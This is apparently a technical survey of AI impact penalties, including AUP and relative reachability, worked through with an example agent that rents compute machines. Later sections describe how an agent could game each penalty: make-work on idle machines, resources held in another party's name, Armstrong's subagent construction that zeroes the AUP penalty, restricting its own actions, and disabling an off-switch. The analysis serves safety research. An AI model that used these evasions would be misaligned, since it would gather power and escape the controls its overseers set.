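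To see why, spread the value of the first goal over time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 10, so the goal can pay 1 per step plus 0.1 for each machine the agent holds. An agent that rents all ten machines now collects 2 per step, worth 20 in total. An agent that does nothing now collects 1 on this step and can rent all ten on the next, so its total is

$$1 + 0.9 \times 20 = 19.$$

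The difference is 1, compared with 10 when the offer was open only once. If the agent rents four machines now and the other six on the next step, it collects $1.4 + 0.9 \times 20 = 19.4$, and the difference is 0.4 instead of 4. In both cases the difference is multiplied by $1-\gamma$, because an agent that does nothing now goes without the machines for only one step. The same reduction let the model-free agent disable its off-switch in the Correction gridworld.

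The scale is now $19 + 10 = 29$, so the charges are:

| Plan | AUP, offer open once | AUP, offer always open |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.014 |
| B, C and D | 0.5 | 0.034 |
| E | 0.7 | 0.36 |

Plan E keeps about half of its charge, since the agent cannot bring the archive back on the next step.

A designer could try to compensate by raising λ, but it would now have to exceed 145 for the agent to prefer plan A to plan C, where 10 was enough before. The larger weight would apply to every other action too. At $\lambda = 145$, an action that lowered the archive goal by a tenth would incur a penalty of 5 points, half the reward for the whole task. The agent might refuse even to correct a file name in the archive if doing so made any auxiliary goal slightly harder to achieve.

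Rollouts restore the full penalty only if the offer closes before the rollout ends, because they compare the agent's situation several steps later. If the provider is still renting out machines then, the agent that did nothing can rent them one step later, and the difference is as small as before. The same is true of a master key that stays on its hook. To impose the full penalty while the offer is open, the designer would have to compute the value of doing nothing on the assumption that the agent never rents afterwards.

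The case for keeping the penalty on renting small depends on the offer staying open. An agent that can rent ten machines whenever it likes already has most of the power that ten machines would give it. The person who opened the account gave it that power, so by this reasoning the designer should worry about the account and not the rental. But if the agent rents ten machines while expecting the offer to last, and the provider then runs out, the agent holds ten scarce machines for which it incurred almost no penalty. Stepwise AUP doesn't add a penalty later, because the provider would have run out whatever the agent did on that step.

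An open offer has the opposite effect on the unused-resource penalty. The formula stays the same, but the agent can avoid idle machines much more easily. With a single offer, it had to guess how many machines it would need and keep a reserve. Now it can rent a machine when the work arrives, so even a small λ should remove most of the idle ones. Plan C still incurs no penalty.

### Handing machines back

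Suppose the agent has already rented ten machines under the single offer, finds that it needs only four, and considers returning the other six. Most designers would want to encourage the return.

Stepwise AUP penalizes the agent for returning six machines. While the agent holds ten machines, the first goal is worth 20 and the second 10, so the scale is 30. Returning six lowers the first goal to 14, so the penalty is 6/30, or 0.2. The decrease-only measure gives the same penalty because the change is a loss, while an increase-only measure gives none.

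Under AUP, an agent that rents ten machines and returns six incurs a penalty of 0.5 for renting and 0.2 for returning. The total of 0.7 equals plan E's penalty for renting four machines and deleting the archive. Keeping all ten would have incurred 0.5. If the offer were always open, returning the six would incur only 0.02, because the agent could rent them again on the next step.

The unused-resource penalty gives the agent a reason to return unused machines if it takes time into account. Under an idle-time charge, or with a refund that shrinks steadily, returning six machines halfway through the task cuts the penalty from 0.6 to 0.3. Under the plain end-of-task count, the penalty is 0.6 whether or not the agent returns them.

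The fault in AUP comes from its baseline. Once the agent has rented the machines, they are part of the stepwise baseline, just as the open door was. The never-acted baseline always compares the agent's situation with a world in which it rented nothing. The penalty for holding ten machines is then 10/20, or 0.5, on every step, and returning six lowers it to 0.2. With this baseline, AUP behaves much like a holding charge. But it also introduces the offsetting problem, in which an agent also undoes the results it was supposed to produce.

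Vika suggests a hybrid for tasks that give a reward only occasionally. The baseline assumes that the agent has done nothing since it last received a task reward. An agent that has not yet delivered the dataset would gain by returning idle machines, because the baseline is still a world in which it has none. When it delivers, the baseline resets to the current situation, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the delivery. But any machines it still holds then also become part of the new baseline, and it can keep them without further penalty. A designer might therefore require the agent to return the machines before it receives the reward.

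### Using things up

Unlike a machine, fuel is consumed when it is used. The robot in the earlier example acquired ten units of irreplaceable fuel for a task that needs three. Suppose the first auxiliary goal is now worth 10 plus the number of units the robot holds. The archive goal is still worth 10, so the scale is 30.

If the robot burns three units, the penalty is 3/30, or 0.1, under both AUP and the decrease-only measure. The unused-resource penalty is 7/10, or 0.7, because seven units remain.

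If the robot also burns the other seven for no purpose, the unused-resource penalty falls from 0.7 to 0, while the AUP penalty for burning all ten in one action is 10/30, or 0.33. Penalizing the unused part of anything that is consumed when used therefore encourages waste, just as an annual budget gives an office an incentive to spend what is left in the last month. Counting returned fuel as if the robot had never taken it fixes this, but only if there is somewhere to return it.

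Krakovna and colleagues note that discounted relative reachability reflects how long it would take to reach a state but not how much reward the agent would lose on the way. If the robot could replace the fuel in one step at ruinous expense, the measure would treat the loss as nearly reversible. The same problem arises with the archive if a data-recovery firm could restore it quickly for a very large fee.

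### An administrator password, used once and kept

Suppose an administrator offers the agent a password only once. The agent needs it for a single repair but keeps it for the rest of the task. Let the first auxiliary goal be worth 10 without the password and 20 with it.

AUP gives the agent a penalty of 10/20, or 0.5, for accepting the password and none for keeping it. If the agent gives up the password after the repair, the value for the first goal drops from 20 to 10 while the scale is 30, which adds a penalty of 0.33. AUP therefore gives the largest total penalty for using the password and then giving it up, which is the best conduct for security. The decrease-only measure gives no penalty for accepting or keeping the password, but the same 0.33 for giving it up.

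The end-of-task count of unused resources is zero, because a single use makes the password count as used. A penalty on idle time works better. If the repair takes one hour of an eight-hour task, the agent is penalized for holding the password during the other seven, and it can avoid that penalty by surrendering the password as soon as the repair is done. Surrendering a password is harder than returning a machine because the agent may still have it in memory, so someone has to change the password before the agent loses access.

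A password that expires on its own avoids the second AUP charge. At expiry the agent loses access whether it acts or not, so there is no difference to penalize. But expiry can also eliminate the charge for accepting the password if the designer uses rollouts like those of Turner and colleagues, which compare values only at the ninth step. If the password expires after five steps, the agent lacks it at the end of both rollouts. The weighted average of Krakovna and colleagues would include the five steps of access. Short machine rentals raise the same problem.

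### A backup that is never needed

An agent that rents four machines for the work and a fifth in case one fails is acting reasonably, even though the fifth will usually stay idle.

The unused-resource penalty applies only to the fifth machine, the spare. The spare adds 0.1 if it stays idle and nothing if the agent needs it, so the penalty depends partly on luck. The agent can allow for that in advance, as the newsvendor calculation did. Under AUP, the spare adds 1/20, or 0.05, whether or not another machine fails, and each of the four working machines adds the same. AUP therefore discourages a spare no more than it discourages a working machine. It may still discourage the spare too much, since a working machine earns a reward on every run and a spare earns one only when another machine fails.

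The penalties also treat data backups differently. Suppose processing the dataset has a one in ten chance of corrupting the archive. Without a copy, starting the job lowers the expected value of the archive goal from 10 to 9, and AUP and the decrease-only measure both impose a penalty of 1/20, or 0.05. If the agent makes a copy first, the value stays at 10 and the penalty disappears, so both measures give the agent a reason to make the copy. The unused-resource penalty ignores the risk to the archive. Unless the designer's definition of use includes standing by, it also counts the copy's storage as idle, so it penalizes an agent that makes a backup more than one that doesn't.

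### A skill learned on the job

While processing the dataset, the agent might work out a faster method that it could apply to almost any data. Such a skill is unlike most resources because it takes nothing from anyone else and the agent can't give it back. A designer would probably leave it off the list of resource types, and then neither the unused-resource penalty nor the flat charge would apply. Even if the designer listed it, the unused-resource penalty wouldn't apply, because the agent used the skill as soon as it had it.

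AUP can penalize the agent for gaining the skill because the skill makes other goals easier to achieve. If the new method raised the agent's attainable value for the first goal from 10 to 15, the penalty would be 5/20, or 0.25. A trick that worked only on this dataset's odd format would barely change that value, so it would incur almost no penalty. A designer worried about power would want this distinction, but it also discourages the agent from getting better at its job in ways its users would welcome.

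The penalty depends on whether the agent could have learned the method later. If the agent can work out the method at any time, doing nothing now delays it by only one step, and the penalty is multiplied by $1-\gamma$, as it was for the machines. The full penalty applies when the chance won't come again, such as when a confidential manual is on loan for an afternoon. A trained agent only estimates these values, and its estimates may jump when it discovers a method it didn't know existed. The size of the resulting penalty would depend on how the agent learned its estimates and whether they change before or after it computes the penalty.

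### Avoiding shutdown

Finally, suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off, and its only chance to prevent this is to disable the switch now. Both auxiliary goals yield reward only while the agent is running. Before it has rented any machines, the goals are worth 20 in total if it disables the switch and 0 if it does nothing.

Disabling the switch changes the auxiliary values by 20, compared with 14 for plan E. If the agent already held ten machines, the change would be 30, so AUP penalizes an escape more heavily when the agent has more machines. However, if doing nothing leads straight to shutdown, the scale is 0 and the formula divides by zero. Turner and colleagues allow the designer to divide by the penalty for some mild action instead. Renting one machine under ordinary conditions changes the auxiliary values by 1. If the designer fixes that as the unit in advance, the penalties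 are 4 for plan A, 10 for plans B, C and D, 14 for plan E, and 20 for disabling the switch.

The decrease-only measure does not penalize an agent for disabling the switch, as in the gridworlds. It does penalize an agent for shutting itself down when it would otherwise have kept running, because its values for both goals then fall to 0. The unused-resource penalty and the flat charge are zero in both cases. An agent that rented four machines, kept all four busy and disabled its off-switch to finish the job would receive no unused-resource penalty.

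The table below compares these cases. AUP here counts both gains and losses, uses the stepwise baseline, and applies to opportunities that come only once. "Permitted" means that the penalty measures the behaviour but does not increase because of it, and "ignored" means that the penalty does not measure the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Unused-resource penalty | AUP | Decrease-only measure | Flat charge |
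|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting a machine and using it for the task | Permitted | Charged | Permitted | Charged |
| Renting a spare machine that never runs | Charged | Charged | Permitted | Charged |
| Running make-work on a machine already rented | Permitted | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Returning idle machines early | Permitted, and lowers the charge if it depends on time | Charged | Charged | Ignored |
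| Burning irreplaceable fuel | Permitted, and lowers the charge | Charged | Charged | Ignored |
| Keeping a password after using it once | Permitted, unless idle time counts | Permitted | Permitted | Ignored |
| Learning a widely useful skill | Ignored | Charged | Permitted | Ignored |
| Deleting the shared archive | Ignored | Charged | Charged | Ignored |
| Disabling the off-switch | Ignored | Charged | Permitted | Ignored |

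## What the designer has to specify for each penalty

The dataset example gives the number of machines, the value of the archive and what the agent could achieve after each action. In practice, a designer has to provide all of this before a penalty can be calculated.

| | Unused-resource penalty | Attainable utility preservation (AUP) | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A list of resource types, each with a unit | A set of auxiliary goals | A description of every state |
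| Measurement | A rule for what belongs to the agent, and a test of use | The best achievable result for each goal | How easily the agent can get from each state to every other |
| Comparison | None | A no-op or another baseline | A no-op or another baseline |
| Time | A deadline, or intervals for counting idle time | A discount factor and any rollout length | A discount factor and any rollout length |
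| Common unit | Exchange rates between resource types | A scale | None, though weights on states are possible |
| Strength | λ | λ | λ |

### Listing resources and testing for use

For rented machines, the provider's bill and monitoring records supply most of the information the unused-resource penalty requires. They show what the agent rented, on whose account, for how long, and how busy each machine was. Money is simpler still, because it has an obvious unit and the agent can return what it did not spend.

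Logs record permissions too, but the designer has to choose which unit to count. The access token in the earlier example gives a coding assistant about 40 tools when it needs two. If the unit is the token, the assistant incurs no penalty because it used the only one it acquired, but if the unit is the tool, the same conduct leaves about 38 unused.

Unused information is harder to define. An agent looking for one record may open twenty files to find it. The designer could count all twenty as used, because the other nineteen ruled out places the record might have been, or could count those nineteen as files the agent acquired but didn't need. Files are also a poor unit, because one may contain a single address and another a million. The designer could count only the copies an agent saves, which a program can check, but that leaves out whatever the agent remembers.

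Influence and goodwill hardly fit the formula. Colleagues who find an agent helpful may start approving its requests without much scrutiny, and no log records when that began or which approvals depended on it. Even with a good measure, penalizing unused goodwill would be counterproductive, because an agent could lower its penalty at the end of a task by calling in favours or offending people. The designer would do better to leave goodwill off the list and restrict whom the agent may contact.

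The ownership rule needs some thought even for machines. If the agent persuades a colleague to rent one, the rental appears on the colleague's bill, so a rule based on accounts would miss it, though such a rule is easy to check. A rule based on who caused the rental requires someone to judge each case. The time window also matters, because a licence bought for a monthly report looks unused on most days.

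Finally, the designer has to decide how much each kind of resource counts relative to the others. Market prices can supply these weights for anything the agent buys, but they measure expense rather than danger. An administrator password costs nothing and may be more dangerous than a hundred machines. Parkinson and colleagues gave reading, writing and administration weights of 1, 3 and 9. These weights are judgements about potential harm, so the unused-resource penalty also depends on human values, though only a few.

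### Can AUP do without the list and the values?

Much of AUP's appeal is that it seems to need neither a list of resources nor a statement of what people care about. The argument is roughly this:

1. A resource worth worrying about helps with many different goals.
2. Gaining or losing it therefore changes what the agent could achieve for most goals, including goals chosen at random.
3. A designer can estimate those changes for a small sample of goals, so nobody has to list the resources.
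4. Random goals contain no information about what people want, so nobody has to specify human values.

Money, energy and computing power help with many goals, but a key to one archive may not. An agent that took the key could greatly harm the archive's owners while barely changing its ability to achieve an average goal. AUP with random goals could therefore assign a small penalty to taking the key, even if the owners strongly wanted the agent to leave it alone.

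The best evidence that random goals can detect important changes comes from the Options gridworld, where Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough. But each of those goals assigned a number to every state, and the states already recorded where the crate was. If the description of the dataset agent's situation leaves out the number of machines, two situations that differ only in how many machines there are receive the same estimated value for every goal. The designer therefore still has to list the resources, but in the description of the state instead of in the penalty.

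Describing everything doesn't help either. Critics have pointed out that goals drawn at random over the whole physical world would mostly concern details such as the positions of air molecules. Naiff and Goel describe a similar problem for measures based on physical change. An AI might calculate that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. A measure based on displaced mass would treat killing everyone as trivial in comparison. Discounting distant effects would remove that example, but the designer would still have to decide which changes matter.

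The attainable value of random goals also changes less with each new option as the agent becomes more capable. In the earlier example of states with random rewards, an agent that can settle in the best of $n$ states expects $n/(n+1)$ per step. A second option adds 0.17 to this, but going from 100 options to 200 adds only 0.005. Turner has made the related point that an agent may get from 0.5 to 0.9 of the best possible result just by being more useful, while getting from 0.9 to 0.99 probably involves taking power from people.

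Estimating the changes is a separate difficulty, and in SafeLife it led Turner and colleagues to derive their auxiliary goal from compressed observations. They also tried a cruder goal, a random weighting of the cells in a shrunken image of the screen. The cruder goal cut side effects by 48% on the task with randomly appearing yellow cells but did little on the other three. A goal with no human values in it can therefore work, but how well it works depends on how the designer constructs it.

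This probably does not carry over to agents that act through language and tools. The SafeLife agent gathered the data for its compression by acting at random. An agent typing random commands would very rarely rent a machine or obtain a password, so the resulting goal would probably contain little about either. Nobody knows how well a language-model agent with ten machines and an internet connection could do, even at a simple goal like making money. Calculating the unused-resource penalty requires only a record of what the agent did, whereas AUP requires a prediction of what an ideal version of the agent could do.

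The designer could choose the goals instead. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using what it learned about those jobs to penalize it in a more ambitious one. The auxiliary goals for the dataset agent might be restoring a file and processing another dataset. This seems the most practical version of AUP, but the designer has to list jobs instead of resources. If none of the jobs could use more than four machines, the other six would add nothing to the penalty. However, a penalty based on one well-chosen job can reflect resources nobody thought to list, such as the faster method the agent worked out for itself.

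So the claim about values is true only in a limited sense. A designer using AUP doesn't have to write down everything people care about, which saves real work, but still has to decide what the state includes, which goals count and how much impact is acceptable. One critic has conjectured that no impact measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still leave the agent useful. The conjecture is unproven, but AUP's record so far does not refute it.

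### The no-op, the horizon and the scale

The no-op is an ordinary move in a gridworld. Naiff and Goel suggest that an agent that outputs text could use an empty string, but sending nothing halfway through a conversation still affects the person waiting. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some environments have no no-op action.

The discount factor sets how far ahead the penalty looks. In Options the best value was about 0.996. Turner and colleagues found that with much lower values, the agent incurred a large penalty just for moving, because what it could achieve depended too heavily on its immediate surroundings. Values closer to 1 made the auxiliary goals slower to learn. Rollout length hardly mattered as long as the rollouts covered the relevant events, but covering them is harder when a machine rental lasts a month than in an episode of 20 steps.

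The scale is supposed to make the penalty independent of arbitrary units. Dividing by the total the agent could achieve after a no-op cancels the effect of multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten, but not the effect of adding ten to each. Adding ten leaves the penalty's numerator unchanged and increases the scale, which reduces the penalty for every action. Dividing by the penalty for some mild action avoids this, but the designer then has to specify which action is mild.

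### Reachability between every pair of states

Relative reachability requires fewer choices from the designer. It needs no auxiliary goals, and the measure already lies between 0 and 1. But it is hard to compute. Krakovna and colleagues estimated how easily the agent could get from every state to every other, and after each move they updated every pair of states that the move might connect. A computer system described by thirty yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of thirty files exists, has about a billion states and more than $10^{18}$ pairs of states.

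They say that the exact measure is intractable beyond gridworlds and propose using a set of representative states. The agent might find these itself by learning policies that lead to clearly different places. If the designer picks them, that choice affects what the penalty protects, as the choice of goals does in AUP. For example, the agent would have a reason to preserve the archive if it existed in every state in the set, but not if the states were specified without reference to it.

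### Choosing λ

None of the three formulas determines λ. Its value depends on the units of reward, so a designer who doubles every task reward must also double λ to keep the agent's behaviour the same. Turner and colleagues say λ loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks the task reward might be, which can guide whether to set it higher or lower but doesn't give a number.

Turner recommends the procedure that Armstrong and Levinstein considered, lowering λ from a high value until the agent does something useful. For this to be safe, useful plans have to become attractive well before catastrophic ones. Suppose the task reward runs from 0 to 1. A useful plan earns 0.5 and has a penalty of 1 before multiplying by λ, while every catastrophic plan has a penalty of at least 10. The useful plan beats doing nothing once λ is below 0.5. A catastrophe that earns the full reward of 1 beats the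 useful plan only if

$$1 - 10\lambda > 0.5 - \lambda, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \lambda < 0.056.$$

At any value between 0.056 and 0.5, the agent acts without causing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe's penalty were only 2, both thresholds would be 0.5, leaving no safe range. In general, when doing nothing earns no reward and incurs no penalty, a useful plan that earns $u$ leaves a safe range if every catastrophe's penalty is more than $1/u$ times the plan's penalty. Turner suggests aiming for a ratio of about ten.

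The designer can still skip the safe range when lowering λ, as Armstrong and Levinstein feared, and Lindner and colleagues point out that steps of a fixed size may always do so. If λ starts at 10 and the designer subtracts 1 each time, it goes from 1 to 0 and misses the range. If the designer halves it each time, it goes from 0.625 to 0.3125, which is in the range. The starting value also has to be high enough, so Turner proposes tying it to something known to be harmless. At first, the penalty for making a single paperclip would equal the value of the whole task. The designer would then allow two paperclips' worth of impact, then three, and so on.

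If the dataset agent is offered the machines only once, this procedure works for AUP. When the designer starts with λ at 80 and halves it to 40, the agent chooses plan A, renting and using four machines. Under the flat acquisition charge, the first plan the agent carries out as λ falls is the one that deletes the archive. Under the unused-resource penalty, the agent rents and uses all ten machines at every λ, so no starting value is high enough. Lowering λ gradually protects the designer only if the penalty is large for the outcomes the designer wants to avoid.

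A value of $\lambda$ that works in one situation may fail in another. If the provider's offer is always open, AUP with $\lambda = 40$ lets the agent take all ten machines, because the penalty for renting has almost vanished. SafeLife gives some hope that settings transfer, since Turner and colleagues tuned theirs on one task and used them on the other three. They raised $\lambda$ during training instead of lowering it, so that the agent learned the task before the penalty became strong. A strong initial penalty can leave an agent doing nothing, but a weak one is safe only where early mistakes are harmless, as in a game.

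### Adjusting λ after each loss

Overman and Bayati (May 2026) remove two items from the designer's list, the best achievable results and a fixed λ. Their overseers can be any functions that return a number. At each step, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \bigl|\,q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\,\bigr|,$$

where $U$ is the agent's own score, $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$, and $a_0$ is the cautious default action. The program then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates λ:

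$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

The designer chooses the target loss $\alpha$ and the step size $\eta$. If both are 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.01. λ therefore stays level overall when one step in ten has a loss of 1 and the rest are harmless.

This rule comes with a guarantee. Let $\bar\lambda$ be a value of λ at and above which the agent always takes the default action. After $T$ steps,

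$$\text{average loss} \ \le\ \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}.$$

The proof depends on λ being a running total of past losses above the target. Once λ reaches $\bar\lambda$, the agent takes the default action, which causes no loss, so λ falls. λ therefore never exceeds $\bar\lambda$ by more than one step, which limits how far the average loss can exceed the target. With $\lambda_0 = 0$, $\bar\lambda = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$ and a target of 0.05, the bound on the average loss is 0.16 after 100 steps and 0.061 after 1,000.

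The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets. It requires that the default action never causes a loss, that at least one overseer scores every other action differently from the default, and that the program observes each loss. If losses arrive up to $D$ steps late, the bound rises by $D/T$.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with annotations for 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as deception and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five overseers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each action for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness or trust. The games don't offer a no-op, so the default was whichever action involved the fewest violations, and the loss counted violations beyond that minimum. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

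| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| λ fixed at 0 | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates came close to their targets, and with a target of 15% the agent lost no reward on average. Reward varied too much between runs for small differences to be meaningful. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 identified the violations, so the losses used to adjust λ depended on the same kind of model judgement as the player's.

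The method makes λ much easier to set, but the designer now has to define a loss, which means saying what counts as harm. AUP was supposed to make that unnecessary. Acquisitions such as renting ten machines or keeping a password usually harm nobody at the time, so unless the loss counts such acts, λ falls while the agent accumulates resources. A designer could count every idle machine as a loss, but would then need once more to list the resources and define a test of whether each is in use.

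Without a lower limit, λ can also fall below zero after a run of harmless steps, and the penalty then becomes a bonus for departing from the default. Stopping λ at zero prevents this and preserves the guarantee. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, since λ rises only after something has gone wrong.

### The challenges of 2021

Lindner and colleagues described the problems that impact measures still faced in 2021. One was setting λ, which designers can now do automatically for harms that are frequent and easy to observe. A cautious default action partly solves the problem that inaction can be dangerous, but someone still has to find a default that never causes a loss.

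Another problem arises in environments where small actions have large, unpredictable effects. If moving at all changes next month's weather, a penalty that compares two exact futures discourages every movement. Lindner and colleagues suggested comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over disturbances the agent did not cause. Nayebi's penalty on changes in expected scores partly does this.

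Researchers have made less progress on telling good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues point out that an impact measure would discourage a chemical plant's controller from capturing carbon dioxide at no cost. Overman and Bayati's formula has the same flaw, because it penalizes an action that the overseers consider better than the default as much as one they consider worse by the same amount.

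Offsetting also remains difficult. An agent should close the door it opened on its way to the shops, but it should not put a vase it rescued back on the conveyor belt. Lindner and colleagues proposed using a map of causes and effects to preserve the effects of completing the task while letting the agent undo everything else. This might work for a task with a clear goal state, but an agent on the open internet doesn't have such a map.

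They also criticized rollouts in which the agent acts once and then does nothing. A robot that jumps couldn't prepare to land. If an agent starts moving a database to a new server, the rollout ends with half the records on each machine, and the penalty includes damage the agent would have avoided by finishing the job. Lindner and colleagues suggest letting the agent follow its current policy in the rollout instead. The penalty for starting the move would then depend on whether the agent has already learned to finish it.

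## How each penalty can be gamed, and what combining them would fix

An agent can reduce even a perfectly specified penalty in two ways. It can take less, or it can find a plan that lowers the measured number while taking just as much. The better the agent is at planning, the more often it will find such a plan.

### Getting round a count of unused resources

The simplest way to game a penalty on unused resources is to give them pointless work. In plan D of the dataset example, the agent kept six unneeded machines busy and avoided a penalty of $0.6\lambda$, or $0.1\lambda$ per machine. A better meter would help only a little. It might detect a program that repeats the same calculation all day, but the agent can vary its pointless work, and checking a sum a third time may be either pointless or prudent. *RLVP* has a design rule that penalties should apply to what an agent does and never to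 what it fails to do. A penalty on idle machines breaks this rule, and the agent can avoid it with almost any activity.

A designer could penalize activity itself. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* includes a small penalty in its training reward for taking many actions and for looping. Suppose the dataset agent receives a penalty of $c$ for each busy machine. If $c$ is less than $0.1\lambda$, the agent still does better by giving idle machines make-work, so the designer has to raise $c$ to at least $0.1\lambda$. But at $0.1\lambda$, busy and idle machines incur the same penalty, so the unused-resource penalty becomes a flat penalty on acquiring machines.

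The agent can also get rid of resources just before the count, for example by deleting data it copied and never read. A complete record of acquisitions solves most of this problem, because the end-of-task formula counts everything the agent acquired, even if it later disposed of it. Late disposal works only if the designer instead counts what the agent still holds at the deadline, or refunds the whole penalty for a last-minute return. Fuel remains a problem even with a complete record, because burning it counts as use.

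Holdings in another party's name are harder to detect. If the agent starts a second program that rents machines on its own account, the agent's penalty stays at zero. Inside a closed system, the designer can log which program started which and count all of their holdings against the agent. Outside it, better records help less, because a colleague who rents ten machines at the agent's suggestion has made a real decision, and the penalty doesn't reflect whose idea it was.

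Metering doesn't help with a resource missing from the list. If the list includes rented machines but not free trials of an online service, the agent can collect free trials without penalty. Better metering of the machines may encourage this, because it closes off other ways of avoiding the penalty. The designer needs a longer list or a penalty that doesn't rely on a list.

### The subagent argument

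Attainable utility preservation (AUP) doesn't depend on a list or on use, so make-work gains nothing under it. But an agent can manipulate its measured ability too. Armstrong, Levinstein's co-author on the earlier impact measure, showed how a *subagent*, a separate agent that the first one builds, could defeat the penalty. The method works because the agent writes the helper's program before building it:

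1. Each $Q_i(s,a)$ in the AUP penalty assumes that the agent drops its task on the next step and pursues auxiliary goal $i$ instead.
2. The agent writes a program for a powerful helper. If the agent turns to an auxiliary goal on the next step, the helper takes itself apart. Otherwise the helper works on the task.
3. The agent builds the helper. If the agent then pursued any auxiliary goal, the helper would disappear. So $Q_i(s,\text{build}) = Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ for every goal, and the penalty is zero.
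4. From then on the agent does nothing. The stepwise baseline compares its action with a no-op, and its action *is* a no-op, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the helper does.
5. The helper has no penalty of its own and can gather as much power as the task rewards. The agent still collects the reward, provided the reward depends on what happens and not on who makes it happen.

The helper only has to help or hinder the agent enough to leave each auxiliary value where it was, which doesn't require dismantling itself. In the dataset example, a helper could rent all ten machines on its own account and refuse to lend them to the agent. The value of the agent's first auxiliary goal would then stay at 10, whereas it would rise to 20 if the agent rented the machines itself.

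The third step is the weakest, because building a helper normally takes many actions and some materials, any of which might incur a penalty. Armstrong gave examples in which the agent avoids any penalty, but didn't prove that it always can. The strategy can still work if building the helper incurs some penalty, as long as it still scores higher than every other useful plan.

One of Armstrong's gridworlds shows what an agent can gain by building a helper. Pressing a blue button earns the task reward, and the one auxiliary goal is to reach a red button. The agent starts eight moves from the red button and is penalized if it becomes better able to reach it than it was at the start. Its only route to the blue button that stays at least eight moves from the red one takes 28 moves. A helper can walk straight to the blue button in nine, so the agent gets the reward sooner by building one if that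 takes fewer than 19 moves.

For this to work, the agent has to give up some control over the helper, which must ignore orders to step onto the red button. If a helper standing beside the button would obey such an order, the agent could achieve the auxiliary goal almost at once, and its measured ability would rise.

An obvious repair is to add the helper's ability to the agent's, but a very simple helper's ability is hard to define. In Armstrong's example, the agent sets a boulder rolling towards the blue button. It makes no sense to ask how well the boulder could do if it decided to go to the red button instead, and it is hard to say how a boulder differs from a robot programmed only to go straight ahead.

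### Which measures a helper defeats

For each of three measures, Armstrong asked whether the agent can build a helper without triggering the penalty and whether it has an incentive to do so.

| Measure | Can the agent build the helper? | Is there an incentive to build it? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Levinstein's list of world features | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Depends on the baseline |
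| AUP | Probably | Yes |

The list of features does best because it describes the world, so a change in air pressure or stock prices counts whether the agent or its helper caused it. This holds only for the never-acted baseline. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that the stepwise baseline fails for every measure once a helper exists, because an agent that does nothing is always in its own baseline state.

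With the never-acted baseline, the result depends on whether the measure penalizes losses or gains. Let $V_i$ be the best result the agent can get for goal $i$, given how the helper will respond, and let $V_i^+$ be the best result if both of them tried. Two can do at least as well as one, so $V_i^+ \ge V_i$. If the baseline value is $V_i^0$, then

$$\max(V_i^0 - V_i^+,\,0) \le \max(V_i^0 - V_i,\,0), \qquad \max(V_i^+ - V_i^0,\,0) \ge \max(V_i - V_i^0,\,0).$$

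The first inequality means that a penalty that keeps the agent's own losses small also keeps the pair's losses small. The second does not limit the pair's gains in the same way. Suppose the baseline value is 10. If the agent alone can still get 10, its measured gain is zero, even if the pair could get 1,000. Naiff and Goel reach the same conclusion in their review, and note that an agent could persuade a person to do what it wants instead of building anything.

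A helper defeats the part of AUP that restrains power but leaves intact the part that protects against losses, the reverse of what AUP's designers would want. The never-acted baseline still restrains the helper somewhat. If the helper were about to step onto the red button, the agent could achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting, so the agent's measured ability would rise. The helper can therefore gain the ability to do almost anything, as long as it doesn't use that ability to achieve the auxiliary goals better than the baseline allows.

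Rollouts have a similar effect under the stepwise baseline, since they include what the helper does while the agent waits. A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argued that a designer could use this to penalize building the helper itself. The auxiliary goal would reward reaching any state other than the one before the helper existed. A static world stays in that state if the agent builds nothing and waits, but if the agent builds a helper and waits, the state changes and the penalty applies. The designer has to describe only the starting state and doesn't need to define a helper.

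Armstrong answered that a penalty for building the helper isn't enough unless it exceeds the penalty for other useful plans. A clever helper can also adjust the auxiliary values more finely than most ordinary actions do, so building one might be the least penalized useful thing the agent could do. The proposed goal also has trouble in an office where files change every minute, because the state would change even without a helper, and the goal could no longer distinguish whether there was one.

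### Turner's reply

Turner offered own-goal AUP partly as an answer to this argument. When the task is the only auxiliary goal, a helper that holds the agent's measured ability constant seems to hold back what the agent wants, so Turner asked why an agent would ever build one.

One answer is that the helper can earn the reward. Once the helper controls the outcome, the agent's own actions make no difference to $V_R$, so a penalty on differences is zero. The agent could still be penalized for building the helper, but Armstrong described a way to avoid that too. If the helper takes three turns to build, the agent programs it to hold the agent back for one turn if it is finished on time, and to start on the task immediately if it is finished a turn late. The helper then starts work in turn 5 whether it is finished in turn 3 or turn 4. At every stage of construction, continuing and pausing lead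 to the same value, so the penalty for building the helper is also zero.

Turner largely accepted Armstrong's more general diagnosis that an agent can undermine AUP whenever it can restrict its own future actions. A helper is only one way to do that. In the two-button gridworld, an agent that made itself unable to turn while walking could go straight to the blue button, because it could no longer turn aside to the red one. Turner wondered whether some design would give the agent no reason to restrict itself, but didn't have such a design.

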